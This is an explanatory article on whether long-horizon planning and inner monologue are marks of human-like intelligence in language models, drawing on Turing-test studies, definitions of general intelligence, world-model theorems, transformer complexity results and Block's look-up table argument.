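# Long-horizon planning and inner monologue as marks of human-like intelligence in AI

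## What planning and inner monologue mean, and why they were proposed as marks of intelligence

Researchers and commentators have proposed long-horizon planning and inner monologue as marks of human-like intelligence in artificial intelligence (AI), meaning features they take as evidence of it. Planning means choosing present actions by representing a future goal and the steps that lead to it, and it is long-horizon when the goal is many steps or days away. Inner monologue is a person's silent talk to themselves and, by extension, whatever in a machine resembles it. The debate mostly concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models produce fluent text, but fluency alone doesn't show what kind of process produced it.

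### How a language model produces text

A language model is a large network of simple numerical operations that predicts how a text continues. Software first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The network then runs once over the text so far, in what researchers call a forward pass, and produces one new token. In *Can an A.I. Make Plans?* (2024), the computer scientist Cal Newport gives the example of "Mary had a little", to which a model will probably add "lamb". The software appends the new token and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete.

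In a forward pass, the text goes through a fixed series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. Newport compares the process to filling in a vast checklist. For a description of a chessboard, some entries might record that the text is about chess, and others that a white knight is on a certain square and protects its king. The comparison is loose, because activations vary by degree and a single property may involve many of them, but it conveys that the network computes a good deal that never appears in its output.

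A language model uses the same number of layers for an easy token as for a hard one. *The Limitations of GPT-4*, an essay on the model that OpenAI released in 2023, describes this limit as a hard cap on sequential thought. A model can get around the cap by writing intermediate steps before its answer, because each step becomes input for the next pass. Researchers call such text chain of thought, or written reasoning, and a single instance of it a reasoning trace. Users of early models got it by asking for it in their prompts. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write at length before answering, typically by rewarding traces that end in correct answers.

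Written reasoning can greatly increase the number of steps a model completes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers, and asked them to keep a running total of the numbers as the words came up. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in a single turn. Its reasoning version, R1, completed more than 100, and OpenAI's GPT-5 completed more than 2,100.

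### What long-horizon planning covers

Suppose a woman is moving to another city. Before she gives notice on her flat, she works out that a new landlord will want proof of income, that the proof depends on a signed contract with her new employer, and that the employer will not send a contract until she names a start date. She therefore has to settle the date first, although it seems unrelated to finding a flat. To see this, she has to look many steps ahead. Such planning can vary in search depth, the number of steps she considers, and in search breadth, the number of first moves she compares.

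Much of the move requires no such foresight. She has to give her new address to the bank, the doctor, the tax office and thirty other organisations, and she already has the list. The job is long, but she only has to skip nothing and copy the address correctly each time. Sinha and colleagues make this distinction between planning, which is deciding what steps to take and in what order, and execution, which is carrying them out.

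Execution is hard even for an accurate system because the chance of an error grows with the number of steps. If each step has a chance *p* of being right, the steps are independent, and errors go uncorrected, then the chance of getting *t* steps right is *p*ᵗ. The chance of a faultless run falls to 50% after about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and after about 693 steps at 99.9%. A system can therefore fail a long task even with a perfect plan, and if a test records only the failure, it will look like a lack of foresight.

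The move also takes six weeks, during which the woman goes to work, catches a cold and loses her first choice of flat to another tenant. After each interruption she returns to the same goal and changes the steps. Holding a goal over days requires memory and persistence, but not necessarily deep search. Someone who thinks only about the next errand can still complete the move if she remembers the goal.

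A language model's persistence depends partly on software outside the network. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt what they do. The code around the model, which they call the harness, constructs the prompts, calls outside tools and keeps a record of where the task stands. When such an agent keeps to a goal for a week, it may do so partly because of the notes stored by the harness.

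A system that plans little in advance does not necessarily lack the ability to plan. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, reports that some systems commit to a full plan before acting, others alternate one step of planning with one of action, and others search over several possible continuations. Which approach a system uses varies with the uncertainty of its environment rather than the sophistication of its model. Similarly, a person looking for a flat in a fast-moving rental market would be unwise to fix every step beforehand.

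A single long task can involve all of these demands, in varying proportions. The usual summary measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would take. A long time horizon is good evidence that a model can complete long tasks, but it does not measure how far ahead the model planned.

### What inner monologue covers

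In people, inner monologue is silent speech that only the speaker can observe, though a person can also do some of it aloud. Sébastien Bubeck, then a researcher at Microsoft, once described to an audience how someone might change one number on the left of 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 to make the total 106. In Newport's account of the talk, Bubeck notices that the total must rise by fourteen, sees a seven on the left, recalls that fourteen is twice seven, and changes the 4 to a 6. "I was thinking ahead about what I'm gonna need," Bubeck said. The monologue and the plan occur together in this example, which may be one reason people tend to propose them together as marks of intelligence.

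A model's written reasoning often reads like Bubeck's account, with its small discoveries and changes of direction. But it is closer to working on paper than to silent speech, because other people can read it if the developer lets them. Its resemblance to human thought is also weak evidence by itself that the model thinks as people do, since a model learns from a great deal of writing in which people explain how they solved a problem. Reading the reasoning also cannot establish whether the model relied on it to reach the answer.

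Some of a model's computation happens in its activations and never becomes text. If a network represents a goal there and uses it to choose the words leading up to it, researchers call this latent planning. Like inner speech, this computation is hidden from other people, but it consists of numbers and can't be assumed in advance to take the form of sentences. A model's written reasoning is in words, as inner speech is, but other people can read it.

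A model can also write out long reasoning without planning ahead, since most of that reasoning may be about the current step. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that reasoned step by step and took whichever step scored best at the moment made short-sighted choices early on and rarely recovered, even in fully predictable environments. Agents that evaluated whole future trajectories before acting stayed on a correct path for much longer.

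### Necessary conditions, sufficient conditions and signs

People who call planning or inner monologue a mark of intelligence may be making any of three claims. The first is that the mark is necessary for intelligence, which a single intelligent being without it would refute. The second is that it is sufficient, which a single unintelligent system with it would refute. The third is only that the mark makes intelligence more likely, and exceptions do little to weaken this claim. In the same way, a removal van outside a house suggests that someone is moving, even though people sometimes move without one and vans sometimes come for other reasons.

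A sign of intelligence can also lose its value as evidence. Chess was long a stand-in for thinking, but after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, the game suddenly mattered less in discussions of intelligence, as Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts. One can see this as moving the goalposts or, equally, as learning. Before 1997 it was reasonable to think that a machine would need general powers of thought to play at that level, and Deep Blue showed that it did not.

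A proposed mark of intelligence may be meant to indicate general intelligence or human-like intelligence, and the difference matters. General intelligence concerns the range of tasks a system can do. In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, with the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen, argued in *Nature* that current AI systems already have it. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that they informally defined it as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and argued that people infer one another's intelligence from behaviour, without examining anyone's brain. Human-like intelligence, as the term is used here, concerns process, meaning that the system does these tasks in something like the way people do.

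The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in a comment below the Daily Nous report that process matters for intelligence of any kind. A sufficiently large look-up table, like the machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined, could give all the right outputs without understanding anything. Maudlin thinks that knowing an answer came from a normal human brain is legitimate evidence about how to interpret it. Chen and colleagues can rely on behavioural tests, which look only at inputs and outputs. Maudlin's position requires process tests, which look at how the output came about, and planning and inner monologue are both features of process.

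### From Turing's game to the missing plan

The best-known behavioural test of intelligence does not explicitly require planning or inner monologue. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A machine might well need to plan to answer the questions Turing imagined about chess, arithmetic and poetry, but the interrogator sees only the answers.

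With language models, the limits of such a test began to matter in practice. In 2023 Bubeck and colleagues published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a study of a pre-release version of GPT-4. By Newport's account, they found that it performed remarkably well in most areas but poorly on tasks that required looking ahead. GPT-4 got the equation above wrong. It also failed a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, that takes only five moves. When asked to write a poem that made sense and whose last line reversed the words of the first, it began with "I heard his voice across the crowd", so it had to end with the nonsensical "Crowd the across voice his heard I".

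The poem best isolates planning, because success depends almost entirely on thinking of the last line before writing the first. The equation also tests arithmetic, which Bubeck called shaky in GPT-4. Bubeck did not treat planning as necessary for intelligence. He said GPT-4 counted as intelligent for anyone who cares about solving problems, abstract thought and grasping complex ideas.

Newport drew a stronger conclusion. He argued that people constantly simulate the future, whether they are weighing a reply in a serious conversation or picking a queue at the supermarket, and that a machine with something like human cognition would have to do the same. Language models never will, he wrote in his own summary of the article, whatever their size or training, because their static, feedforward architecture passes information through the layers once, with no chance to go back and explore an alternative.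 Newport expected progress from joining language models to separate planning programs. But *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) argues that a model that cannot reason cannot make up for it by delegating to helper programs, because deciding how to divide a problem among them is itself planning, which requires reasoning.

Successes were also open to doubt. An article in Communications of the ACM reports that when researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects in planning problems, GPT-4's scores collapsed, while standard planning software had no trouble. GPT-4 had probably produced some of its earlier correct plans by recalling similar problems.

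A reader of Newport's summary pointed out that the architectural argument is weak because only the production of a single token is feedforward. Each token goes back in as input, so the whole system contains a loop, and a user can ask the model for a plan and then have it follow that plan. Later developments supported this objection. Models now write out long reasoning before they answer, and they complete long tasks. The failures of 2023 reflect GPT-4 as people used it then, and the prediction that no language model could overcome them was wrong.

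In the meantime, language models passed Turing's own test. The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2025) ran it with 126 undergraduates and 158 online participants recruited through Prolific, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. An interrogator chatted on a split screen with a human and an AI system for up to five minutes and then decided which was the human. Some of the systems had instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The test also included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could detect a weak opponent. Jones and Bergen (2026) added a 15-minute version with 205 new participants in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

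| System | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

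Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person nearly three-quarters of the time, but only when it had the persona. Without one, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. The persona changed GPT-4.5's manner but not its abilities, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the game ranks systems by intelligence. Interrogators also made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Ignorance was among the more reliable signs that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen suggest that the game now tests humanlikeness, or more exactly how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human. The median five-minute game had eight messages, so the interrogator had little chance to find out whether either witness could plan.

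## Does general intelligence require planning and inner reasoning? Definitions and theorems

Whether general intelligence requires planning depends partly on how one defines general intelligence. If a definition lists planning among the required abilities, planning is necessary by definition, and critics can only dispute the definition. If it mentions only results, someone would have to show that a system can't achieve them without planning. Researchers have proposed definitions of both kinds, and have proved theorems about what a system must contain, and how many steps it must take, to get certain results.

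### A definition that counts only results

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, drew from psychologists' many definitions the common idea that intelligence is an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this idea into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E.

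- π is the agent, meaning any rule that takes the history of what the agent has seen, done and received and gives its next action.
- μ is an environment, such as a game. After each action it returns an observation and a reward, and the rewards determine what the goal is.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
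- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit, so an environment of 10 bits counts for 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits for about a millionth.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The formula has no term for how the agent chooses its actions, and Legg and Hutter state that it places no limits on the agent's internal workings. They discuss a statement by 52 experts that lists planning among the abilities involved in intelligence, and agree that an agent unable to plan would succeed less often. But they treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities, and other abilities, including some that humans lack, might have the same effect.

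One of their examples shows how planning can raise the score. An agent at the foot of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then get a much larger one by sliding down. It will rest if it considers only its next reward, but climb if it adds up the next two. An agent with a fixed habit of climbing would get just as much reward on the slide without looking ahead. But that habit would fail in environments where climbing never leads to a reward, so foresight raises the score mainly because the formula covers so many environments.

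Planning is not enough for a high score either. Deep Blue searched far ahead, but only in chess, which is one complex environment among infinitely many and carries very little weight. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation, because the simple program can exploit basic regularities in almost any environment.

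A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. It considers every possible future course of events, weighs each by its probability, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. Legg and Hutter thus describe their ideal agent entirely in terms of looking ahead. But the score depends only on an agent's actions, so a system that chose the same actions in another way would score the same. Legg and Hutter accept this even for Ned Block's giant look-up table, and say they do not care whether a successful agent uses a clever algorithm or a list of stored answers.

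No computer can run AIXI, and none can calculate the formula exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes a practical test hard to build. Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification but welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to performance across many environments.

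### A definition that lists human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper lists ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics and visual processing. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of statistical work on human ability tests. Each ability contributes up to 10% of an overall score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

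Planning is one of five parts of on-the-spot reasoning and contributes 1% of the total. The sample problem is to plan a 14-day trip with seven days in Reykjavik, four in London and five in Bucharest, where the traveller must meet a friend between days 10 and 14. The only direct flights are between London and each of the other two cities, so London must come in the middle, and Bucharest must come last to fit the friend's dates. The traveller therefore spends days 1 to 7 in Reykjavik, 7 to 10 in London and 10 to 14 in Bucharest, with each travel day counting for both cities. Solving the problem requires some foresight, but only over three stops.

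| Ability | Maximum | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| On-the-spot reasoning, including planning | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 10% | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| All ten abilities | 100% | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 received full marks for planning in October 2025 but fell far short of AGI, so by this definition planning is not sufficient for AGI. Whether it is necessary depends on how strictly one reads the score. A system that could do everything except plan would score 99%, which is formally short of AGI, but the missing 1% hardly looks like a fundamental deficit. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that the total can mislead, so they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

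Inner speech is not on the list. Working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time, comes closest. In one sample task, the test-taker has to give a few nonsense words in alphabetical order. A person might repeat the words silently while sorting them, but the examiner sees only the answer. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both received full marks for the text part of working memory but lost marks on sounds, images and combinations of the two.

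The zero for long-term memory storage may matter more for long-horizon planning than the single percentage point for planning itself, because a system that cannot remember what happened yesterday will struggle to keep to a goal for weeks. Developers can work around this by having a model reread very long texts or by storing notes outside the network. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of generality. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, a workaround that succeeded in enough environments would count as part of an intelligent agent.

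Even this definition is behavioural in practice, because people grade answers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition leaves open whether a system may rely on prompting to show an ability. It also concludes that the systems of 2025 do not meet the definition, which requires parity across the full profile. Chen and colleagues, who argued in 2026 that AI already has general intelligence, required only that a system be able to do almost all human cognitive tasks.

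### Plans as a remedy for limited agents

The two definitions do not explain why an intelligent agent would make plans. The philosopher Michael Bratman's explanation, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), starts from human limits. Deliberation takes time and attention, so people cannot deliberate afresh at every moment. They also have to coordinate what they do today with what they will do next month and with what other people will do. A plan helps with both problems because it settles what a person will do and keeps that decision in place.

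Suppose the woman who is moving to another city decides to start her new job on 1 March. She can stop comparing dates, book a removal van for the last week of February, and let her landlord find a new tenant. She doesn't need to know yet where she will put the furniture. Plans in Bratman's sense are usually partial, and people fill in the details as the time approaches. People also tend not to reconsider their plans. If she reconsidered the start date every morning, neither she nor her landlord could rely on her decision.

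Plans are therefore close to indispensable for agents with limits like ours, but not necessary for every possible intelligence. AIXI would recompute the best action in each cycle and never have to commit to a plan. It looks ahead without planning in Bratman's sense, whereas a person may keep to a plan for years after thinking about it for a minute. A machine that could deliberate again quickly and with little computation would need settled plans less, though it might still need them to work with people who relied on it.

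### What an agent must know to reach distant goals

Bratman's argument concerns what agents gain by planning. Researchers have also studied, more formally, what any agent must contain if it reliably reaches distant goals, whatever its method. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, agents that are general enough must have internal representations of the world. This result limits the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 claim that intelligent behaviour can arise without such representations because an agent can keep consulting the world itself.

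A world model here means an approximation of how the environment responds to actions. For each state *s*, action *a* and possible next state *s′*, it gives an estimate of the probability *P* that taking *a* in *s* will lead to *s′*. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent can get from any state to any other and sees the current state completely. It always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.

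Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, and the number of subgoals is its depth *n*. A goal may also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot may either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. Richens and colleagues require only that the robot's chance of success be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this robot must succeed at least 72% of the time.

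They prove that anyone who can pose such goals to the agent and watch its choices can work out an estimate *P̂* of each probability, with an error no greater than this:

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a true probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 at depth 50 and about 0.03 at depth 500. The bound therefore tightens as the agent masters longer sequences. For rare events, the bound is larger relative to the true probability, so an imperfect agent may model them poorly.

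The proof uses the agent's choices to estimate probabilities in its environment. For example, suppose a robot will try a sticky door 20 times, and an experimenter offers it two ways to succeed. It can press a red button first and then have the door open at most *k* times, or press a blue button first and then have the door open more than *k* times. If the door opens on 35% of attempts, a perfect robot will press blue when *k* is 6 and red when *k* is 7, because seven openings or fewer are more likely than not. From this switch, the experimenter can infer that the door opens on roughly a third of attempts, although the robot has reported nothing. More attempts make the estimate more precise.

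The argument for a world model does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent can be optimal if it knows which action is most likely to work, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover even a rough estimate of the probabilities from its choices. The argument therefore applies only to behaviour over several steps, where one would expect planning to matter.

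Real agents may do very well on some long goals and fail completely on others, which breaks the assumption of a maximum failure rate. To test whether the method would still work, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed some goals completely at every depth tested. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

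Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, showed that some such unevenness is unavoidable. They proved that if a less than optimal agent chooses each action from the current state and goal alone, it will exceed any given failure rate short of total failure on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. For instance, an agent that shops online may depend heavily on knowing what happens when it submits a checkout form, but hardly at all on knowing how most other pages work. For the event with probability 0.5 and the failure rate of 0.1, they bound the error at about 0.04 at depth 50, but only for transitions that pass the test.

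### Having a world model and planning with it

An agent could use a world model to plan, but Richens and colleagues state that their theorem does not show that the agent does so. By analogy, a printed guide might list which train to catch first for every pair of stations and every arrival time. A reader could reconstruct much of the timetable from the guide, and in that sense the guide contains it. But the guide's compilers worked out the routes before printing it, and no route-finding happens when a passenger looks up an entry.

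The goals in the proof also require less foresight than their depth suggests. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they cannot fully observe. In that extension, an optimal agent can move at random after its first action, because it will eventually reach every state it needs and loses nothing by taking longer. Its only real decision is which alternative is more likely to succeed. The robot at the door needs to know how often the door opens and do some arithmetic, but it does not need to find an efficient route to the door.

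Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking time might make the extended result false. The result also depends on stating goals in terms of the true state of the world. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, the agent may not need to know the underlying world at all, as in the extreme case where it always receives the same observation.

How much a world model tells us about intelligence also depends on how broadly we use the term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers apply it to video generators and learned simulators, among other things, and that even a rule for choosing actions can be regarded as implicitly containing a world model. The good-regulator theorem of 1970 supposedly proves that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system, but Richens and colleagues object that its "model" could be a rule that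 takes the same action in every state. Their own theorem requires probabilities that match the environment, which is a much stronger condition. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) extends this work to agents that must infer from experience what kind of environment they are in, and whose memory must therefore contain the relevant information.

These results make a good case that reliable success over many steps requires knowledge of how the world works. Planning is an obvious way to use that knowledge, but the theorems do not establish whether it is the only way.

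### What a network can compute before it writes

An agent that knows how the world works may still be unable to use that knowledge, because some conclusions depend on a long chain of earlier ones. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network with a fixed number of layers. A transformer can do many computations in parallel within a layer, but each layer needs the output of the one before it. Two groups have worked out mathematically what this means for a transformer that must answer immediately, and what changes when it can write out its reasoning first.

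Take five cups, A to E, standing in a row. Someone calls out a long series of swaps, and the task is to give the final order:

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Positions 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| Positions 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| Positions 4 and 5 | C E B A D |

A person who writes down each row needs to look only at the latest row and the next swap. A thousand swaps require a thousand rows, but no row is harder to write than the one before. A transformer can work the same way if it writes each row before producing the next.

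Without writing, a network has to combine all the swaps within its fixed number of layers. It could do better than one swap per layer by combining neighbouring swaps into pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps would take about ten rounds, and a million about twenty. Because the number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the series while the number of layers stays the same, a network may handle short series in one pass and fail on longer ones.

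Tracking the cups is hard because the order of the swaps matters. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 turns A B C into B C A, whereas the reverse order gives C A B. Telling whether the number of swaps is even is easier, even for a long series, because a system can count them in any order. Mathematicians know shortcuts for tracking four cups or fewer, but none for five.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how a transformer's power grows with the number of intermediate steps it may write. It states the result in terms of complexity classes, groups of problems that a given kind of machine can solve. In the table, *n* is the length of the input.

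| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| In proportion to log *n* | Only problems in L, which need very little memory |
| In proportion to *n* | All tasks like the cups, where a system with a fixed number of states updates its state after each input |
| A polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

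A few extra steps therefore help little. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. The gains in the last two rows apply to a slightly modified transformer. A polynomial number of steps could still be too many to run in practice.

One problem on their list, deciding whether a map of one-way connections contains a route from one point to another, is close to planning. A standard transformer probably cannot solve it in a single pass for maps of every size, but it can with a number of steps proportional to *n*². Many plans involve working out whether a goal is reachable, so a system limited to one pass would fail at some planning problems for lack of serial steps, even if it knew every connection.

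Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, tested the idea by training transformers with and without intermediate steps. A single-layer transformer could learn one of their four tasks, a form of addition that can be done in parallel. The other tasks included combining permutations, which is the cup problem in mathematical form. A transformer that answered these directly needed a great many layers or did not learn the task at all, while a shallow one could learn them with intermediate steps.

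### How firm the limits are

Some of the limits rest on unproved assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal's argument that a transformer cannot track the cups in one pass assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹, which contains the cup problem. This is a standard conjecture in complexity theory.

Li and colleagues showed that transformers that round every number to a fixed number of digits can, without written steps, solve only problems in AC⁰, a class smaller than TC⁰. Mathematicians have proved that the cup problem is outside AC⁰, so these transformers cannot solve it without written steps, even if TC⁰ and NC¹ turn out to be equal. The proofs of what written steps make possible would also still hold in that case.

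The theorems describe what a transformer could do with ideal settings. They do not guarantee that training will find those settings, or that a model will make good use of the steps it writes. They also apply to problems that grow without limit, so they can't by themselves show that a particular model will fail at 20 swaps.

These results also don't show that reasoning has to take the form of language. A row such as C E B A D records the state of the task without using a sentence. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that the proofs typically use the written tokens to store the state and memory of a simple computer, whose steps the transformer carries out one at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal trace the original limit to the lack of recurrent connections, which would let a network feed its results back into itself. A network with such connections could take more serial steps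 without writing anything.

The mathematics thus supports only a narrow claim about inner monologue. Some problems require many steps in sequence, and a system with a fixed number of layers needs some other way to perform them. Written reasoning is one way, and a silent inner voice might be another, but only because it too could carry a result from one step to the next.

### Chess without search

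Chess seems to demand this kind of sequential work. A player has to consider the opponent's replies, the answers to those replies, and so on, and the continuations multiply too fast for anyone to examine them all. Memorising the right move for every position is also hopeless. The strongest engines, such as Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, therefore combine a search through continuations with a neural network that estimates how good each resulting position is.

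Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer on chess positions together with Stockfish's assessments of the possible moves. During a game, the transformer estimated the value of each legal move, and the system played the one with the highest estimate without searching the moves that might follow. It played strong chess, so strong chess does not require planning if planning means running an explicit search before each move.

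The word "amortized" in the title suggests a different reading. Amortised computation is done in advance so that its results can be used many times later. Stockfish searched when it assessed the training positions, and the transformer learned to predict the results. Like the printed railway guide, the transformer relies on much work done earlier, but it can also respond to positions that were not in its training data, so it must have learned something more general than a list of answers.

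The network may also do some planning of its own, even without a search program, since researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside another chess network. The theorems about fixed depth do not rule this out, because a network with many layers can fit several dependent steps into one pass. They do not rule out strong play either, because they concern problems that keep growing, and a chessboard always has 64 squares.

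The experiment therefore counts against the claim that intelligent behaviour requires a visible search at the moment of acting. It is weaker evidence that a system can do without any planning, since planning by another program helped to produce the behaviour. Similarly, a practised player can see a good move at once after years of working through positions slowly. An observer who saw only that move could not tell how much of the reasoning behind it was recent.

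Doing the planning during training is a disadvantage when the task changes. Legg and Hutter remark that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess. A network that has learned to predict the value of moves under the old rules might not be, because it may now favour bad moves. A program that searches can use the new rules as soon as it has them, although its estimates of positions may also need revision. Planning in advance is much harder for general intelligence, which involves many goals and unfamiliar situations, than for a single game with fixed rules.

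## Why identical behaviour need not show identical thinking

Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that sensible conversation, like a good chess move, does not reveal what kind of process produced it. He defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing behind it. On this view, two systems could give the same replies to anything anyone might say, even though only one of them thinks. If Block is right, a test of planning or inner monologue based only on outputs leaves the same doubt about how those outputs were produced.

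### The definition Block set out to refute

Block argues against behaviourism about intelligence, the view that being intelligent consists in behaving, or being able to behave, in certain ways. He first revises the view several times to fix its weaknesses.

The crudest version defines intelligence as passing Turing's game. The game then cannot be wrong, so it makes no sense to ask whether a system that failed was intelligent anyway. Defining intelligence as a disposition to pass allows for flukes and off days, but human judges still decide what passes. Block thinks they may reject an intelligent machine because its style of thought seems mechanical, or accept a mindless one. The chatbot ELIZA had about 200 lines of code and chose stock replies by picking out keywords such as "father". Even so, the secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so she could talk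 to it in private.

Block therefore drops the judge and supposes, as a large concession, that someone could define a sensible reply without mentioning intelligence. He also replaces the disposition with a capacity, because a paralysed person and a clever person playing dumb both have the capacity to answer questions but are not disposed to. The final definition equates conversational intelligence with the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses to any sequence of verbal stimuli. This means the system must be able to handle everything the other person might have said, as well as what they actually said.

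### A machine with a reply for everything

Block then describes a machine that meets this definition. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. A very large team of programmers lists every conversation in which the machine replies sensibly, modelling its replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha might say.

When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types its fourth sentence. If the interrogator asks whether she likes the sea, "Aunt Bertha" might complain that it ruins her hair. The machine produces this complaint without ever working out what the sea has to do with hair, and then keeps only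 the conversations that open with that question and that complaint.

The machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, so it counts as intelligent under the definition. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Any joke it makes was thought of by one of its programmers before the conversation began. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones's brilliant play on both boards is no evidence of his own intelligence.

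Block answers the objection that every program owes its abilities to its programmers by arguing that a machine equipped to learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence, just as people do although their parents worked hard to produce it. He thinks the table machine lacks intelligence because it does so little. He adds in a footnote that it would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, without programmers.

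### Why the argument does not demand a human-like mind

Block argues that psychologism allows beings who think differently from people to be intelligent. He imagines Martians who behave just like us. They trade with us, write for our journals and make films that we enjoy. Psychologists from both planets then discover that the two species have very different mental mechanisms, much as two teams of engineers might solve the same problem in different ways. One team's design might draw inferences directly from English sentences, while the other's first translates them into a logical notation. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent.

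He therefore rules out at least one way of producing sensible behaviour without requiring any particular alternative. He suggests that intelligent processing needs a certain "richness", which may have to do with general principles of learning and problem solving, but admits he can't say much more. He argues only against the claim that the right behaviour is sufficient for intelligence. His argument doesn't show that planning or inner speech is necessary, since a Martian might have nothing like inner speech and still be intelligent.

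### How large the table would be

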